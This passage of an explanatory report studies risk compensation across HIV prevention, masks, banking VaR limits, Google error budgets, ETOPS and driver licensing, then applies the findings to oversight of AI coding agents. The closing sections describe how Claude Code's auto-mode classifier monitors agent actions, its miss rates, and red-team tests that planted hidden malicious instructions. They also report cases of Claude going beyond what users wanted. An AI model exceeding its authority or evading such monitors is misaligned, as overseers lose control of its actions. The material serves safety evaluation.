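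Other sexually transmitted infections give a more objective measure, because PrEP doesn't prevent gonorrhoea or chlamydia. If men on PrEP took more risks, they should have caught more of these. Doctors diagnosed a bacterial infection in 57% of the men on PrEP and 50% of the men waiting for it. But the men on PrEP also had more tests, an average of 4.2 against 3.6, and McCormack and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for this.

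Even a large change in behaviour would have cancelled little of PrEP's benefit. Marcus and colleagues cite an estimate that daily PrEP reduces the risk of infection by 96% to 99%. By the formula in the first section, exposure would have to rise 25-fold to cancel a 96% reduction. If a guardrail prevents a fifth of an agent's errors, a 25% rise in exposure would cancel its benefit.

PROUD also admitted only men who had recently had anal sex without a condom, so its participants had less caution to give up. Dunn and Glidden note that the trials did not include men who have always used condoms, and warn that these men might stop once they can get PrEP. Similarly, in the operator model described earlier, the largest offsets came from operators who had been holding back because they feared losses.

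Surveys suggest that some men might be less careful if they could take PrEP. According to *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% of respondents in a French survey said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. Trials published by the time of that paper had found no such change. People may predict their own behaviour badly, or the trial participants may not have been representative.

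Sex workers who take PrEP, a drug that reduces the risk of HIV, have a financial reason to use condoms less, because clients pay more for sex without one. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, 2025) randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP, and analysed the 308 who were still doing sex work and answered the final survey. Three to eight months after the first group's referral, 46% of that group were taking PrEP, compared with 11% of the delayed group. The women referred immediately did not report using condoms less, and were 11 percentage points more likely to say they had used one with each of their last three clients. The programme also brought women into contact with health workers who advised them to keep using condoms, which may explain the increase.

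The women may not have answered accurately. To check, Toh and colleagues gave them a list of statements and asked only how many were true. A random half of the lists included a statement about using a condom, so the difference in the average count showed what share of women had used one, without any woman having to admit that she hadn't. Among women waiting for PrEP, condom use was about 15 percentage points lower by this method than by direct questions. If women on PrEP overstated their condom use more than the others did, the survey could have missed a real fall.

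Toh and colleagues add that compensation seems more common in recent PrEP research, most of which covers men who have sex with men. This may be because more people now know how well PrEP works. Similarly, operators might respond only weakly to a new kind of dynamic limit at first, and more strongly once they trust it.

Some risky behaviour comes from disinhibition, which *Give PrEP a chance* distinguishes from compensation. Disinhibited people have lost the self-restraint that normally keeps them from taking risks, for example because they are drunk. In PROUD, 44% of the men had recently taken drugs associated with sexual disinhibition.

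### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that masks would make the public less careful about keeping their distance. Luckman and colleagues (2021) tested this in two online experiments. They showed participants simple pictures of everyday situations in which the participant, a stranger, both or neither wore a mask, and asked how far from the stranger they would stand, sit or walk. Participants chose to be closer when either person wore a mask, especially if they believed that masks worked. They were only answering questions about pictures, so the experiments don't show how close people would get to a real stranger.

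*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* also found that masks reduce the distance people keep, but concluded that any compensation was partial at best. It distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, Wilde's idea that people try to keep risk at a fixed level. A person who steps closer to a masked stranger is compensating, whether or not they are aiming for a fixed level of risk.

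Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) argued that the fear of risk compensation was a greater danger than compensation itself, because it could delay useful measures. They pointed to six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, in which researchers tested masks and also recorded how often people washed their hands. Mask wearers did not seem to wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. However, the experiments were not designed to test for compensation.

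Luckman and colleagues asked about distance, while the evidence from Mantzari and colleagues concerned handwashing, so both could be right. People may give up inconvenient precautions and keep those that take little effort. Approving every refund by hand is inconvenient for an operator, which makes it more like keeping two metres apart than washing hands.

### Security software

Christin and colleagues (2011) studied whether people would let unfamiliar software act on their own computers, a decision closer to an operator's. They offered people online a small payment to download and run a program without telling them what it did. Of the people who looked at the offer, 22% ran the program when the payment was one cent, and 43% when it was a dollar.

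They also found that computers with security software were slightly more likely to contain malware. People who feel protected may run riskier programs, or some people may have installed the security software because they already had malware. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the software to a random group of users and record which programs they ran afterwards.

The payments had a clearer effect than the security software. Paying people a dollar nearly doubled the share who ran the program, although the higher payment did not make the program safer.

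### Finding no effect and being unable to detect one

A study can find no statistically significant change either because behaviour stayed much the same or because the study was too small to tell. The range of values that fits the data helps to distinguish the two.

| Study | What it compared | Best estimate | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues | Chance of starting receptive anal sex without a condom, for people who thought they had the drug rather than the placebo | 10% lower | 40% lower to 40% higher |
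| McCormack and colleagues | Odds of rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia, for men on PrEP rather than men waiting for it | No difference | 28% lower to 38% higher |
| Toh and colleagues | Condom use with the last client, for women on PrEP rather than the same women without it | 8 points higher | 10 points lower to 26 points higher |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for McCormack and colleagues' range, which is a 90% interval. All three include a fairly large increase in risky behaviour. Toh and colleagues planned to detect a change of about 17 percentage points in condom use among women on PrEP. But they had fewer women and a smaller difference in PrEP use between the groups than expected, so they had only a 24% chance of detecting a change of that size in condom use with the last client.

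Small studies can also exaggerate an effect. With 40 people in each group, as in the balloon experiment, a difference must be at least about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect of wearing a helmet were 0.2 standard deviations, about one such study in seven would find a significant result, and nearly all of those would report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If journals published that surprising result and rejected the other six, the published evidence would make a weak effect look strong. There is no proof that this happened with helmets, but both supportive studies attracted a lot of media attention.

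Researchers sometimes repeat a weak result without checking it. Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study, and 15 of them treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admitted making the same mistake in an earlier report.

Researchers and funders may also have an interest in the answer. Opponents of helmet laws often use risk compensation as an argument. Igor Radun co-wrote the review that found little support for compensation and both critiques of the helmet studies. Gilead, which makes the drug used in PROUD, helped fund the trial, and the funders' employees took part in its design and analysis. Independent replications would be worth more than another study from the same groups, though none of this makes the results wrong.

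### When do people compensate?

James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, proposed in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, and they have both a reason to change their behaviour and enough control to do so. Gamble and Walker's result would be an exception if it held up, because their participants didn't think of the helmet as protection.

In *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers*, women who started PrEP did not have more unprotected sex, as measured by biological traces of semen. The paper explains this using similar conditions. The women knew they were taking PrEP and could probably have stopped using condoms, but they may not have felt protected because many took the pills irregularly. Depending on the visit, 43% to 78% said they had taken every pill in the previous week.

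The women in Dakar had similar doubts. Only 38% of those on PrEP thought they would be very unlikely to catch HIV from a partner who had it if they used PrEP alone, while 91% thought so if they also used a condom. They may have kept using condoms because they didn't fully trust the medicine.

### A dashboard that announces wider permissions

No study appears to have tested Hedlund's conditions on people who run AI agents, so applying them to operators is an inference. Suppose the manager of the online shop sees on a dashboard that the refund agent has reached the top tier and no longer needs approval for refunds.

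The manager has clearly noticed the change, but managers wouldn't always notice. AGENTCAP recalculates an agent's trust score after every action, and a manager who gets no message might not learn that the agent has regained a permission. Guardrails that work in the background are also easy to overlook.

It is harder to predict whether the manager will feel safer. A helmet adds protection, but a promotion removes a check, since nobody will approve refunds before they go out. The manager may become more careful if they think about the missing check, or less careful if they think about the good record that earned the promotion. The wording could affect which happens. "Trusted agent" suggests that the agent is safe in general, while "no serious errors in 500 refunds under $20" shows how little the record covers.

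Most managers would have a reason to give the agent more work, because that costs less than paying employees to do it. The experiment by Christin and colleagues suggests that even a small payment can persuade people to run software they know nothing about. But the women in Dakar could also earn more by taking more risk, and Toh and colleagues found no fall in condom use. A manager who would be blamed for a large mistaken refund, and get no credit for the staff time saved, has good reason not to give the agent more work.

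In a small shop, the manager also has control, because they choose the agent's tasks and decide how carefully to check its work. In a large company, one team may set permissions while another assigns the work, so the person who reads the dashboard may be unable to increase the risk. Rules can limit control too, as Utah's agreement with Nolla does. A cap of $20 a refund would stop the shop's manager from giving the agent larger refunds, but the manager could still send it more small ones or stop reading its log.

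## What happens when limits loosen after a calm period?

People in banking, software operations, aviation and driver licensing have worked under limits that, like dynamic limits on AI agents, can loosen after good results. The outcomes differ widely. Lending booms and banking crises have tended to follow calm financial markets, while airlines now fly two-engine jets hours from the nearest airport and rarely have a serious accident.

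### Value-at-risk limits in banking

Many banks limit their trading with a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, define it as the smallest loss that the bank has no more than a fixed chance of exceeding, such as 1%. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so

VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of the position

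where volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes. Suppose a trading desk has a VaR limit of $10 million. When volatility is 2%, the desk can hold about $215 million. If volatility falls to 1%, it can hold about $429 million. Nobody decided to trust the desk with more money, but its permitted position doubled because the market was quiet.

If volatility then jumps to 3%, the VaR of a $429 million position rises to $30 million, three times the limit, and the desk has to sell about $286 million to comply. If it had stayed at $215 million, it would have needed to sell only about $72 million. Many banks may have to sell on the same day, and their sales push prices down, which raises volatility and tightens everyone's limits again. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, therefore solve for borrowing and volatility together instead of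 treating volatility as independent of what banks do.

If the desk had kept its old position, the fall in volatility would have cut its VaR from $10 million to $5 million. If it instead takes a larger position that uses its whole limit, its VaR returns to $10 million, which offsets 100% of the reduction. But the rule's designers allowed the larger position, so under the definitions in the first section it counts as intended widening and the offset is zero. In either case, the desk will lose twice as much in a crash as it would have at the old position.

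Adrian and Shin tested whether whole banks behave this way. They looked at leverage, which is a bank's assets divided by its equity, the part of its funding that it doesn't owe to anyone. If a bank always keeps its equity equal to its VaR, then

leverage = 1 ÷ VaR per dollar of assets

and leverage doubles when measured risk per dollar halves. The prediction held up well in the 2008 crisis. At eight large US banks, VaR per dollar rose far above its usual range, leverage fell sharply in the second half of 2008, and the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed.

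The response was weaker over the whole period. In data on five investment banks, the estimates imply that leverage rose by 30% to 39%, instead of doubling, when VaR per dollar halved. By the offset formula, the banks used up 30% to 39% of the fall in measured risk. This is a correlation from a handful of firms, and leverage may also have risen because banks have more good loans to make when the economy is strong. The result also depends on how leverage is measured. Leverage based on the market value of a bank's shares rises in a downturn instead of falling. Adrian and Shin use the accounting value because it tracks how much banks lend.

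They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on how bankers feel about risk. In their model, a bank's creditors cap its leverage to keep its chance of failure constant, so they let it borrow more when risk looks low. The result resembles Wilde's target level of risk, except that a contract sets the target.

VaR also reacts late, because banks estimate it from past prices. The market's forecast of risk, inferred from option prices, peaked in December 2008, but the banks' VaR per dollar didn't peak until June 2009. A limit based on an AI agent's last 30 days of errors would have a similar delay. It would still be loose when trouble began and could stay tight after it had passed.

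### The volatility paradox

Brunnermeier and Sannikov argue in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* that lower underlying risk can make a crisis more violent, which they call the volatility paradox. In their model, skilled investors borrow from households to buy productive assets, and they borrow more when underlying risk is lower. They can absorb a small loss by paying themselves less for a while. After a large loss, they have to sell assets to households, who use them less productively, so prices fall. The lower prices make the investors poorer and force them to sell more.

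The investors in the model know that crises happen and borrow heavily anyway, so warning them wouldn't remove the danger. When they can hedge their individual risks with one another, they borrow even more and the whole system becomes less stable.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov recommend requiring banks to build up reserves in good times and relaxing that requirement in bad times. This is nearly the reverse of a dynamic safety limit. The difference makes sense if tightening itself does damage, as when it forces every bank to sell at once. Tightening the limit on one shop's refund agent does little harm. But if thousands of companies use the same model and a fault in it suspends all their agents at once, their employees may not be able to take over the work.

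The paradox comes from a model. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) looked for evidence of it in stock market records from 60 countries, a few of which go back to 1800, and in a list of 259 banking crises. For each country and year, they estimated the usual volatility from earlier data and measured how far actual volatility was above or below it.

Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility itself didn't after adjusting for inflation, public debt and other conditions. The link was strongest using an average over the previous five years, and weaker using one year or ten. One possible explanation is that people need several calm years to change their expectations, but after long enough the calm no longer seems unusual. Lending booms and higher leverage also tended to follow calm periods. Given one year in which a crisis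 began and one in which none did, low volatility alone would identify the crisis year about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Danielsson and colleagues found no link between volatility and crises before 1914, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in 24 richer countries between 1967 and 2006, using either of two lists of crises, and argue that this sample was too small. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean the finding depends on which countries and years are included. The data also describe whole countries. Widespread optimism could both calm the markets and increase lending, in which case the calm wouldn't be what led banks to lend more.

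### Error budgets at Google

Google sets many of its software teams a limit on failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that should answer 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter, which leaves an error budget of 0.001%. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses 20% of that budget. As long as some budget remains, developers can release new versions, which is risky because any release may introduce a fault. If they use it all, releases stop while engineers work to make the service more reliable.

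Error budgets explicitly encourage teams to use spare reliability for releases. Google treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because users rarely notice the difference between very reliable and extremely reliable services. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an excerpt from Google's book on running services, describes teams that "aim to spend the error budget getting maximum feature velocity."

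Suppose a service is allowed to fail on 250 requests a day. Old faults cause 150 failures and new releases cause 100. Engineers then fix most of the old faults, which cuts the failures they cause to 50. The developers can now release often enough to cause 200 failures a day, bringing the total back to 250. As with the trading desk, all of the improvement has gone into extra activity, and the rule's designers intended this.

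However, the error budget counts failures that have already happened, while VaR forecasts losses from recent prices. If the faster releases go badly, the failures show up in the count within days and the team stops releasing. This can prevent a second terrible release, though it can't limit the damage from the first.

The usefulness of the count depends on how it defines a failure. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. If each counts as one failed request, a team could stay within its budget while leaking private data. Google says shutting down the service would make sense in the second case. It also calculates that raising a service's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 if the service earns $1 million. That figure is based on the company's lost revenue and leaves out the harm to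 users.

The budget restrains teams only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch and the target stays fixed. Google mentions that a team that struggles to launch features may choose to loosen its target, which gives it a larger budget. The manager of the refund agent could do the same by raising the error rate at which the agent loses its permissions. Google also designed the system it describes, and it doesn't compare failures at services with and without a budget, so its account can show how the incentive works but not how well.

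### Chubby's planned outages

Chubby is a Google service that helps large groups of computers agree on which of them is in charge of a task. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports 61 outages in a combined 700 days of operation across several installations. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most applications much. The other nine average one every 78 days per installation. If these longer outages came at random, a developer who watched one installation for a month would have about a 68% chance of seeing none.

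Developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system that made hundreds of machines spend tens of minutes recovering whenever Chubby switched to a new main server. Burrows writes that this multiplied the effect of a single failure by a hundred, in both time and the number of machines affected. At that stage, Google reviewed teams' plans in advance, gave them software that isolated their applications from outages, and used each outage to find applications that depended too heavily on Chubby.

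These measures weren't enough for the worldwide version of Chubby, which failed so rarely that teams kept adding dependencies on it. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, the company began taking Chubby offline on purpose in any quarter when real failures hadn't already brought its availability down to the target. These outages are meant to reveal unsafe dependencies soon after teams add them. The chapter advises engineers not to exceed their targets by much, because users rely on the performance they get rather than the published target.

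Chubby is the closest match in these four fields to the worry about AI agents. Teams saw that it hardly ever failed and built more on top of it, which increased the damage each failure could do. They did this without a rule that let them depend on it more as its record improved, and they probably didn't think of it as taking a risk. Google's account is anecdotal and gives no figures for how many dependencies teams added or how much harm they caused.

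The number of dependencies matters even when each is reliable. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, stress that a service can't be more available than its dependencies allow. If it needs three other services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three will be working only 99.7% of the time. If a shop instead makes refunds, stock orders and customer emails depend on one agent, the agent's failure rate stays the same, but each failure stops all three kinds of work.

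### Two-engine flights over the ocean

If an airliner with two engines loses one, it has to reach an airport on the other. Regulators once kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport, according to Defense Daily. The ETOPS (extended operations) rules let them fly farther from one if their combination of aircraft and engine has a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns.

FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the US aviation rules, normally requires a combination to have at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience across the world fleet to qualify on its service record. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, the fleet must also normally average no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over 12 months. If the rate is above 0.02, the manufacturer must also list changes that would bring it down to 0.02. Rules reproduced by the repair stations' trade association, ARSA (2024),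 require the fleet to stay at or below 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes away, and 0.01 beyond that.

The chance that the second engine also stops before the plane can land is roughly the shutdown rate multiplied by the flying time to the airport, if the engines fail independently and the remaining one is no more likely to fail than usual.

| Time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops on the way |
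|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | About 1 in 18,000 |

A VaR limit lets a bank double its position when measured risk halves, so none of the improvement is left as a safety margin. Under ETOPS, the engine shutdown rate has to fall by 60% before a twin-engine plane's permitted flying time from an airport rises by half, from 120 minutes to 180. The chance of losing the second engine on the way there therefore falls, even though the plane may fly further from an airport.

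The evidence behind each step is also much stronger than a short run of clean results. A fleet at the limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, enough to estimate the rate and learn why engines stop. AGENTCAP, by contrast, restores an agent's payment permission after 79 normal outcomes.

Each airline must also monitor its own engines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline that flies more than 120 and up to 207 minutes from an airport must review its operations if its 12-month shutdown rate exceeds 0.03. Suppose an airline has ten such planes, each flying 4,000 hours a year. Its engines run for 80,000 hours a year, so three shutdowns in a year would trigger a review. If the true rate were 0.02, it would still have three or more shutdowns in about one year out of five by chance. A review suits such a noisy measure better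 than an automatic cut because investigators can find out whether the shutdowns have a common cause.

Airlines can also lose permission. *Continuing the Etops Debate*, an early critique of the rules, reports that one transatlantic airline had its ETOPS authority severely reduced after too many engine failures and maintenance problems in 1989. Longer distances also came with extra duties. The rules in the Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) cover checks before departure, monitoring oil use, limits on working on both engines during the same maintenance visit, and plans for looking after passengers stranded at remote airports.

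Regulators raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and removed the fixed ceiling in 2007, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*. The Airbus A350 can now fly up to 370 minutes from an airport.

### What the ETOPS safety record shows

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) argues that ETOPS made flying both safer and cheaper. No airliner on an ETOPS flight is known to have crashed into the sea because its two engines failed for unrelated reasons, but such a crash should be so rare that its absence proves little. Defense Daily put ETOPS traffic at about 1,000 flights a day when the longest limit was 207 minutes. Even if each of those flights lasted eight hours, always stayed 180 minutes from an airport and had engines at the 0.02 limit, the calculation above implies less than one double failure in a century.

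Failures with a shared cause are the greater danger, and shutdown rates reveal little about them. In 1989, volcanic ash near Anchorage stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, as AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* recounts. The crew restarted them and landed safely, but the ash caused $80 million of damage. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with two engines ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after a badly fitted part caused a leak. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. AI agents often share causes of failure too, because thousands of them may run the same model.

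Another question in the early critique was why manufacturers didn't put the more reliable engines on new planes with three or four engines, which would then have had both better engines and spare ones. This is in effect a complaint about offsetting, because airlines used part of the improvement in engines to fly long routes with fewer of them. Passengers may have become safer than they were on older planes, but they may also have given up some of the safety of four-engine planes with the same new engines in exchange for cheaper and more direct flights. Nobody can calculate the offset without choosing between these baselines, and the shutdown rates don't show which one is right.

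### Licences that widen in stages

Graduated driver licensing gives teenagers more freedom in steps. They first drive with an adult, then alone with restrictions, typically on late-night driving and teenage passengers, and finally without restrictions. Progress depends mostly on age and time, though many US states also require a period without crashes or traffic offences.

In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US states between 1986 and 2007. Where a graduated licensing programme restricted both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower for 16-year-old drivers and 12% higher for 18-year-old drivers than without a programme. Masten and colleagues estimated that the programmes were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18. If the programmes caused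 both changes, the increase at 18 would offset about 81% of the reduction at 16.

The increase is uncertain, because the range that fits the data runs from 1% to 23%, which nearly includes no change. Even if it is real, it may have little to do with risk compensation. Most programmes end at 18, so some teenagers may avoid the restrictions by waiting until then to get a licence. Others may reach 18 with less practice in difficult conditions. The rates are also per head of population, so they would rise if more people started driving at 18, even if each drove as carefully as before.

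Unlike a teenager, an AI agent on probation usually doesn't get better at its work unless somebody changes the model, its instructions or its stored memories. Keeping it away from disputed refunds for six months therefore deprives it of little useful practice.

### Why did some limits work better than others?

| Case | What has to look good | What people do with the improvement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
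| VaR limits | Recent price changes | Hold larger positions | More borrowing in calm markets, then forced sales |
| Error budgets | Count of failed requests | Release software more often | Releases stop when failures use up the budget, but there is no published comparison |
| Chubby | No formal rule | Build more systems that depend on it | Rare outages did more damage |
| ETOPS | Engine shutdown rate | Fly further from airports | Much longer routes with a good safety record |
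| Graduated licensing | Age, time and often a clean record | Drive at night and with passengers | Fewer deaths at 16, with a disputed rise at 18 |

Outside control of a limit may help, as it may have with ETOPS, where regulators set the limit and airlines can't widen it for themselves. But it isn't enough. States control graduated licensing, with mixed results, and in Adrian and Shin's model a bank's creditors let it borrow more in calm times. A long record isn't enough either, since banks had decades of price data before 2008.

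In these cases, whether a calm record remains a good guide after a limit loosens seems to depend on how using the wider limit changes the risk. Flying further from an airport doesn't make an engine more likely to stop in any given hour, so the shutdown rate remains a fair guide. When banks borrow more because prices have been steady, they make the next fall in prices worse, and the record of steady prices no longer describes the risk. More dependence on Chubby didn't make it fail more often, but it made each failure more disruptive, and availability figures don't measure that disruption. Releasing software more often does cause more failures, but an error budget counts them quickly. In graduated licensing, a clean record from daytime driving is weak evidence of how safely someone will drive at night with friends in the car.

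ETOPS also kept part of each improvement as a margin and added new precautions, which VaR limits don't do. Any of these features could explain its success, and engines were becoming more reliable for commercial reasons anyway. Five cases are too few to separate so many explanations, particularly when people chose to write about most of them because of how they turned out. The outcomes also differ in kind, since banking crises involve whole economies and engine failures involve single flights. A list of crises also leaves out the losses that VaR limits prevented on ordinary trading days.

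The refund agent is more like the banks and Chubby than like an aircraft engine. Suppose its record comes from a period when it could refund only $20 without approval. If that limit rises to $2,000, people who had no reason to deceive it before may now try. The higher limit could therefore raise its error rate, and each error would lose up to a hundred times as much money.

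## What do operators do when agents get better guardrails?

People let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do more without asking as they gain experience with it. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In early 2026 it asked for approval before most of these actions, unless the programmer had told it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

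More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

### Why do experienced users approve more?

At least four explanations fit the rise in automatic approval:

| Explanation | What changes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Users know what the agent does well and how to stop it | No more harm, despite fewer approvals |
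| Trust | Users think the agent is safer than they did at first | More freedom after clean sessions, less after mistakes |
| Complacency | Users stop paying attention | More missed mistakes on the same kind of work |
| Risk compensation | Users assign riskier work because the agent seems safe | More valuable data or live systems within the agent's reach |

Learning probably explains part of the pattern. Claude Code had manual approval on by default, so some new users may not yet have found the setting to turn it off. Better models could also have produced it. Among Anthropic staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

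Some evidence also points to trust. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were becoming more willing to leave Claude to work alone. However, the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against complacency than it seems. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who has switched off the prompts can only interrupt. If each turn contains five prompts and a user refuses 7% of them, that user steps in at least once in about 30% of turns, far more than 9%. Most interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases people were adding technical context or correcting Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing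 too much.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, but it did not measure whether those tasks were more dangerous, so it is unclear whether this is risk compensation. A harder task isn't necessarily more dangerous, since rewriting a large program on a test copy is hard but fairly safe, while deleting a customer database takes one short command. In data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. People may care less about supervising complex work, or they may find it impractical to approve hundreds of steps.

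The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. People who gave up after a bad experience aren't in that group.

In effect, each user applied an informal dynamic limit, widening Claude's permissions as their impression of its record improved. The study shows that many people widen them, but it can't be used to calculate an offset fraction because it has no figures for harm before and after.

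### How auto mode works

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a guardrail called auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that people who see too many prompts stop reading them closely.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the programmer can review and undo them later. The second model, called the classifier, checks most other actions, including commands and web requests.

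The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, in case they lead the classifier to allow an action it should block. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions.

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second step cut this to 0.4%.

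The second look also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

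When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

This fallback resembles the narrowing half of a dynamic safety limit, but auto mode's classifier doesn't become more lenient as an agent builds a clean record. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that users and company administrators choose how much Claude may do without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Auto mode can therefore show how people respond to a better guardrail, but not how they respond when an agent gains more freedom through good performance.

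### The August 2026 tests

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision.

In the largest study, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were doing ordinary coding research. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

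| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having both the classifier and the tester check each command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like complacency, because the testers had not chosen riskier work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, and recommends that developers slow people down at important points.

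The testers may have been more careless than real users because none of their own files were at stake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The classifier's task was also easier than it often is in practice, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than one that goes slightly beyond the user's request.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

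This comparison addresses offsetting more directly than the experiment does, because these users could change what they asked Claude to do. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. If the system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, auto mode would be slightly worse, with about 7 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 compared with about 6 in manual mode.

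Users also chose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. Kunsman uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when Claude is working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve more dangerous work.

Anthropic also commissioned outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted harmful actions in real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of hiding malicious instructions in content that Claude would read, ten times each, and none worked on any of the three Claude models it tested. By the rule of three, zero successes in 72 separate attacks puts the success rate below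 about 4%. The 720 attempts don't support the tighter bound of about 0.4%, because repeats of the same attack aren't independent.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that sells Claude Code, and much of it appeared in the announcement of a product change. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubted that any classifier could stop an attack hidden in a software package that the agent installs by following a project's instructions. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which limits the possible loss even when the classifier fails.

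### Independent tests on vague requests

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on tasks that leave the agent's authority unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests such as cancelling computing jobs or deleting old files. Each request had a clear aim but left some detail unspecified, such as exactly which files Claude could delete.

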